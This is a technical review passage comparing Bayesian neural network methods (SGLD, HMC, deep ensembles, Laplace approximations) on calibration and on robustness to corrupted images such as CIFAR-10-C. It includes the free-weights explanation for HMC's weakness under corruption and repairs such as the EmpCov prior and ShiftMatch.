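| Method | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 4.71 | 2.53 | 22.64 | 4.97 |
| SGLD | 4.65 | 1.11 | 22.58 | 3.92 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 4.54 | 0.66 | 21.63 | 1.38 |

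Plain SGLD had almost the same error as SGD but less than half the ECE on CIFAR-10, so better calibration need not depend on better accuracy. Cyclical SGLD did better still, but its ECEs of 0.66 and 1.38 per cent are close to the 0.8 and 1.3 per cent that Guo and colleagues got by rescaling one network. The comparison is rough because the networks and training differed between the two studies, but it gives no evidence that sampling achieves a lower ECE than rescaling by one constant.

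Sampling helped more when Zhang, Wilson and De Sa trained with weights and gradients stored as 8-bit numbers, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors. SGD's ECE rose to 3.40 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 10.38 per cent on CIFAR-100, while a version of SGLD that allows for the variance of the rounding had ECEs of 0.60 and 3.19 per cent. Temperature scaling might have removed much of this difference, but they again did not apply it to the SGD network.

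Sharpening the posterior makes the members agree more, so their average loses less confidence. This may partly explain why the Brier score and ECE improved at low temperatures in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments. They did not fit a τ to the T = 1 average. Doing so might have closed some of the gap in ECE and NLL, but it could not have closed the gap in accuracy, since rescaling an averaged prediction leaves its top class unchanged.

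### A comparison with suspect calibration figures

Fadel and colleagues report calibration for the same runs in which SGLD did well on the two easy datasets and failed on SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The gap in the table is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Dataset | Gap, one network | Gap, SGLD | Gap, ensemble of five | ECE, one network | ECE, SGLD | ECE, ensemble of five |
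|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +1.0 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.247 | 0.067 | 0.116 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +5.9 | 0.0 | +0.3 | 0.153 | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| SVHN | +1.6 | −32.0 | −1.0 | 0.055 | 0.321 | 0.051 |
| CIFAR-10 | +4.5 | −15.0 | −2.8 | 0.075 | 0.153 | 0.064 |

The single network was overconfident on all four datasets, and averaging lowered the gap (confidence minus accuracy) every time. On Fashion-MNIST, SGLD reduced the gap to zero. On CIFAR-10, ensembling turned 4.5 points of overconfidence into 2.8 points of underconfidence, so ECE improved only from 0.075 to 0.064. The large negative gaps for SGLD on SVHN and CIFAR-10 come from the failed runs.

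The reported MNIST ECEs cannot be standard ones, because a standard ECE never exceeds the error rate plus the mean shortfall of confidence from 1. For the single network, that limit is 1.4 plus 0.4 per cent, or 0.018, but the reported ECE is 0.247. The SGLD and ensemble ECEs also exceed their limits. Fadel and colleagues may have weighted the bins differently, so the gaps are safer to use than the ECEs.

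The ensemble's reported NLL also looks wrong. On Fashion-MNIST it was 0.670, against 0.410 for the single network and 0.316 for SGLD. By Jensen's inequality, the members' mean NLL must have been at least 0.670, although they had the same training settings as the single network. Either the members were much worse than that network, or the figure is not the NLL of their averaged probabilities. This matters because SGLD appears to beat the ensemble easily on NLL, while the ensemble was more accurate.

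### What ECE can hide

Even a correct ECE is a poor basis for ranking methods. It uses only the probability of the top class, but a doctor choosing among three diagnoses might need all three probabilities to be right. In Fadel and colleagues' results, the single network on Fashion-MNIST and the failed SGLD chain on CIFAR-10 both had an ECE of 0.153, although the chain was wrong on about half the images.

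Chance also adds to the ECE, because a bin's measured accuracy varies even if its true accuracy equals its confidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier puts 9,000 of 10,000 test images in its top bin, where its accuracy is 99 per cent, and the other 1,000 are spread evenly over nine lower bins, where its accuracy is about two-thirds. Its expected ECE is then about 0.4 per cent instead of zero. A difference between 0.66 and 0.83 per cent is therefore weak evidence that one method is better calibrated.

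Ashukha and colleagues also tested the thresholded adaptive calibration error, which covers every class, ignores very small probabilities and puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin. Its ranking of ensembling methods depended on the threshold and the number of bins. The choice of score can also affect how well a method appears to perform. Cheng and colleagues found that the Laplace approximation did well on NLL but considerably worse on ECE on all three of their datasets. They had selected training settings by validation accuracy, which may have favoured accurate networks over calibrated ones.

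### Rescaling the average as well

Averaging and rescaling can be combined, so the most useful comparison rescales both the average and the single network. Neither Fadel and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues compared against a rescaled network. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) applies temperature scaling to every method, including networks with a single output layer, on subjective language tasks. Rescaling the cyclical sampler's average by a single constant cut its ECE from 0.193 to 0.079 and its Brier score from 0.826 to 0.788. The average was therefore badly calibrated before rescaling, and a user who sampled to avoid that step would have gained little.

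One can divide each member's logits by a temperature τ before averaging, or average first and then rescale the log of the averaged probabilities. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports nearly identical NLL and ECE for the two orders, but only the second is sure to preserve the ensemble's accuracy. Suppose three networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.12. Their average is 0.507, so the ensemble predicts the first class. If each member is first rescaled with τ = 2, the probabilities become 0.60, 0.60 and 0.27, their average falls to 0.493, and the ensemble predicts the second class.

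Rescaling does little to help a user decide which predictions to distrust. In the 24 runs on subjective language tasks, the rankings of examples by confidence before and after rescaling had a correlation above 0.97. Averaging can change this ranking because it lowers confidence on images where the networks disagree. That would fit Brosse and colleagues' selective-classification results on ImageNet, where averaging helped with or without SGLD's added noise.

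## Whether the gain survives corrupted images

Researchers often recommend Bayesian averaging for images unlike those in the training set, because the sampled networks' predictions should differ on such images, making their average less confident. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. SGLD kept its lead over a single SGD network, but HMC, their most exact sampler, lost its lead.

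### Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C

They took the networks they had trained without augmentation for the clean-image experiment and tested them on 16 corruptions at all five strengths. The figures are means over three runs. HMC's own agreement figure compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Points lost | Agreement with HMC, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
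| One SGD network | 83.44 | 71.04 | 12.4 | 72.01 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45 | 75.40 | 11.1 | 75.47 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49 | 76.99 | 11.5 | 79.29 |
| SGLD | 89.32 | 78.80 | 10.5 | 77.99 |
| SGHMC | 89.38 | 78.20 | 11.2 | 78.98 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.63 | 76.43 | 13.2 | 80.93 |
| Cyclical SGHMC with preconditioning | 87.46 | 73.42 | 14.0 | 79.65 |
| HMC | 89.64 | 70.91 | 18.7 | 86.00 |

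HMC was 6.2 points ahead of the SGD network on clean images and, on average, 0.1 points behind it on corrupted ones. It fell much further behind at high corruption strengths. On the most heavily pixelated images, HMC was 44 per cent accurate and the SGD network 69 per cent. SGLD did best, with 27 per cent fewer errors than the SGD network and a lead of 1.8 points over the ensemble.

Among SGLD, SGHMC and cyclical SGHMC, the methods that agreed more with HMC were less accurate on corrupted images. The preconditioned sampler doesn't fit this pattern, because it both agreed less with HMC and was less accurate than cyclical SGHMC. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that Bayesian methods that do well on corrupted images may do so because they approximate the posterior poorly.

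### Weights that the training images leave free

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, while the right label for any given input stays the same.

The corner pixels of the MNIST handwritten digits are 0 in every image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Every posterior sample gives this weight a random value from the prior. In ordinary training, only weight decay acts on the weight, pulling it towards zero.

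Consider a two-class classifier with the logit

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₂ is 0 in every training image and both weights have the prior N(0, 1). Suppose w₁x₁ is 3 for some test image, so the correct class gets a probability of 0.95. A corruption then changes x₂ from 0 to 2. The point estimate has w₂ = 0, so its logit is still 3. Each posterior sample adds 2w₂ to the logit, and this term has a variance of 2² × 1 = 4. About 7 per cent of the samples have w₂ below −1.5 and now choose the wrong class, and the averaged probability falls to 0.87.

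In the linear example, the average loses confidence but not accuracy. It still ranks the correct class first because the added noise is as often positive as negative. More generally, the paper proves that free weights do not hurt the average in models that are linear in their weights.

Hidden layers can turn the noise into errors. A common type of hidden unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the clean part of an image gives such a unit an input of −1, so it should output 0. With the same added noise, its output averages 0.40 over the posterior samples, and the later layers receive a signal unrelated to the image. If the corrupted value is large enough, a sampled network's predicted class depends on its random weights instead of the rest of the image.

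Noise also accumulates across many free weights. With 100 black pixels, a prior variance of 0.01 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3 on each pixel, the variance of a hidden unit's input increases by 100 × 0.01 × 9 = 9.

This can also happen with inputs that vary. If two neighbouring pixels always had equal values, the data would determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. A corruption that made the pixels unequal would then let that random difference affect the output. Convolutional layers apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, so the relevant patterns are those within a patch. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly equal, so the data barely constrain some combinations of weights.

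Pixel noise should therefore do the most harm, while shifting the image sideways should do little because the patches stay the same. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found roughly this with small networks. On CIFAR-10-C, HMC did worse than a single network on every kind of noise, and on MNIST it was most competitive on shifted, rotated and rescaled digits. Blur also harmed HMC badly, which fits the theory less well because blurring makes neighbouring pixels more alike.

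Two further tests support the explanation. Noise along the 50 directions in which MNIST images vary least harmed the posterior average much more than the point estimate, while noise along the 50 most variable directions affected both about equally. The theory also predicts that HMC should perform poorly with very small training sets, which leave more directions unconstrained. With 50 training digits, HMC was 53.4 per cent accurate and the point estimate 66.4 per cent, but with 1,000 digits both were about 90 per cent accurate.

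### Three repairs

The first repair changes the prior. The *EmpCov* prior that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose for the first layer is

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, or of their patches in a convolutional network. The constant α sets the scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the training inputs have variance s², the prior variance of the weights is αs² + ε. In the worked example s² is 0 for x₂, so with ε = 0.0001 the corruption would add 0.0004 to the variance of the logit instead of 4.

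With this prior, HMC became much more robust and roughly matched a deep ensemble of ten networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with the largest gain on noise. HMC still did worse than a single network on low-contrast images, and the prior alone helped little with a convolutional network on MNIST. The prior also lowered HMC's accuracy with a fully connected network from 90.8 to 87.0 per cent in a test where ten pixels revealed the correct label during training but not at test time. Those pixels vary a lot in training, so the prior allows large weights on them.

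The second repair is to sharpen the posterior by lowering its temperature T. A free weight at temperature T has T times its prior variance, so at T = 0.001 the added logit variance in the example falls from 4 to 0.004. Izmailov and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a small fully connected network. Under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3, the SGD network's accuracy was nearly 60 per cent, while that of a single HMC sample at T = 1 was about 20 per cent. At T = 0.001, HMC was about as robust as SGD. Changing only the prior's width did not close the gap, perhaps because a narrow prior also restrains the useful weights, whereas sharpening strengthens the likelihood along with the prior.

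They expected the same benefit on CIFAR-10-C but did not test it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues later tested it with a small convolutional network at T = 0.01. Sharpening helped against noise but gave only a marginal gain across all corruptions, and it considerably lowered accuracy on clean images, so we cannot count on it as a general remedy.

The third repair leaves the posterior alone and corrects the network's inputs and internal signals at test time. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, call their method ShiftMatch. For a single feature, it amounts to

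x′ = (x − m_test) × s_train/s_test + m_train

where m and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation over a batch of corrupted test images or over the training images. A feature that was always 0 in training has s_train = 0, so ShiftMatch sets it back to 0. The full method works at every layer and also matches the correlations between neighbouring positions. It leaves the training images unchanged, so Wang and Aitchison could reuse the HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues had released.

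At the strongest corruption, ShiftMatch raised HMC's accuracy by 24.6 points and the 50-network ensemble's by 12.4 points. HMC's larger gain is what one would expect if free weights caused much of its loss of accuracy, but with ShiftMatch the two methods performed about equally. ShiftMatch also needs a batch of test images with similar corruption, which the other methods do not, so a user with one foggy photograph could not apply it.

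### Why SGLD lost less than HMC

The theory explains why several other approximate methods are robust. Every member of a deep ensemble is roughly a point estimate, with the weights that the data leave free near zero. SWAG samples around weights that weight decay has already shrunk. Mean-field variational inference treats the weights as independent. If the data fix the sum of two weights but not their difference, it can keep the sum accurate only by giving both weights narrow distributions, which also narrows the distribution of the difference. On MNIST with Gaussian noise, mean-field variational inference was 62.5 per cent accurate, compared with 43.2 per cent for HMC and 70.6 per cent for the point estimate.

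SGLD is harder to explain, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues do not discuss it in detail. SGLD adds noise to every weight, so it should eventually spread the free weights as widely as the prior does. The chain's settings suggest that it ran long enough for this. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.000001, the influence of a free weight's starting value decays over about 200,000 steps, or 390 epochs. By the end of the 1,000-epoch burn-in, the weight's variance would have reached about 99 per cent of the prior's.

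If that estimate is right, SGLD's free weights were about as random as HMC's, but SGLD lost only 10.5 points of accuracy to corruption, while HMC lost 18.7. Free first-layer weights may matter less in a 20-layer ResNet than in the small networks where the theory has most support. Alternatively, SGLD's errors may have helped. Minibatch noise tends to push a chain out of sharp regions, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, so SGLD may have spent less time there than HMC did. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues argue that low-density posterior samples are relatively sharp and therefore more vulnerable to corruption.

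This second explanation is a conjecture, but it would be simple to test. If minibatch noise makes SGLD more robust, larger minibatches should make it less so. If the explanation is right, SGLD's lead on corrupted images comes from sampling the posterior inexactly, and a more accurate version could lose that lead.

### Whether HMC had found the posterior

These comparisons treat HMC as a reference for the true posterior. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) questioned that in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* by reanalysing the three released HMC chains. All three chains predicted the same class for 90 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 test images, but for fewer than 60 per cent under some corruptions. Their accuracies differed by up to 8 points on the same corruption, and the second chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption tested.

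Having only 240 samples per chain does not explain why the three chains disagree. Sharma and colleagues built simulated chains by resampling the first chain with replacement, and these agreed with one another on more than 94 per cent of images in every dataset. They conclude that each chain explored only part of the posterior, and that more chains would probably find regions that none of the three visited.

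The free weights probably do not explain the disagreement either. A chain that explores those weights well collects many independent draws from the prior, so their effect on the average should be much the same in each chain. The chains more likely differed in weights that the data do constrain, which fits the earlier finding that the convergence diagnostic R̂ was very large for some weights.

The HMC accuracy of 70.91 per cent is an uncertain estimate of what the exact posterior average would achieve, but this uncertainty does not show that the exact average would be robust. HMC trailed SGLD by almost 8 points, while the standard deviation of HMC's accuracy between runs was 0.9 points. To close that gap, the regions of the posterior that HMC did not visit would have to be much more robust than those it did. The result for inputs that never vary is also a theorem about the posterior, so it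 does not depend on the sampler.

### Later tests, and ImageNet-C

SGLD did worse on corrupted images in a later experiment. Kim and colleagues ran SG-MCMC methods with a cyclical schedule on the same ResNet-20 design, also without augmentation. SGLD's error was 15.2 per cent on clean images and 30.9 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 21.2 per cent on corrupted images for Izmailov and colleagues' SGLD. Kim and colleagues used 19 corruptions instead of 16, and the two samplers had different schedules, so the gap has several possible causes. But SGLD's robustness clearly depends on how it is run.

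Kim and colleagues did not include an SGD network or a deep ensemble, so we cannot tell from their results whether SGLD still beat either of them. As a rough comparison, the single SGD network of Izmailov and colleagues had an error of 29.0 per cent on corrupted images, slightly lower than that of Kim and colleagues' SGLD.

The paper's own method, which makes the samples more varied, lowered the error of SGHMC from 13.3 to 12.1 per cent on clean images and from 23.4 to 21.8 per cent on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs resembling CIFAR-10. On corrupted images the error fell only from 29.2 to 28.7 per cent, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.8 points, so there is little evidence that more varied samples helped with corruption.

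Sampling only some of the weights may be more promising. Sharma and colleagues applied SWAG to a larger network, a WideResNet, and compared its NLL on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C. Sampling all the weights gave a lower NLL than the single network, especially under strong corruption. Sampling only the input layer and the first block of layers lowered it further, and storing those samples took about an eleventh as much memory. SGLD can move farther through weight space than SWAG, so it might behave differently.

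Outside SG-MCMC, deep ensembles still set the standard. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) tests a variant of the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100. At the mildest corruption strength, a deep ensemble reached 66.3 per cent accuracy and the new method reached 62.3 per cent, with almost equal expected calibration errors of 0.045 and 0.047.

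No one appears to have published a test of SGLD or a related sampler on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet. The closest result is in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020), whose method shares most weights among ensemble members and treats only a small set of multipliers as random. It outperformed a single ResNet-50 in accuracy, NLL and calibration on both clean and corrupted images. The paper compares the method with the samplers of Zhang and colleagues and of Heek and Kalchbrenner on clean images only, and predicts that it would beat them on corrupted ones. Wang and Aitchison also used ImageNet-C, but with an ordinary trained ResNet-50.

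The theory of free weights suggests that corruption should do less harm at Heek and Kalchbrenner's temperature of 1/5 than at T = 1, because the free weights vary less. The result of such a test would also depend on the width of the prior and on the data augmentation. Random flips and crops leave neighbouring pixels as similar as before, so they would not constrain the free weights. Adding a little noise to the training images would constrain them, but the network would then have been trained on the kind of noise used in the test.
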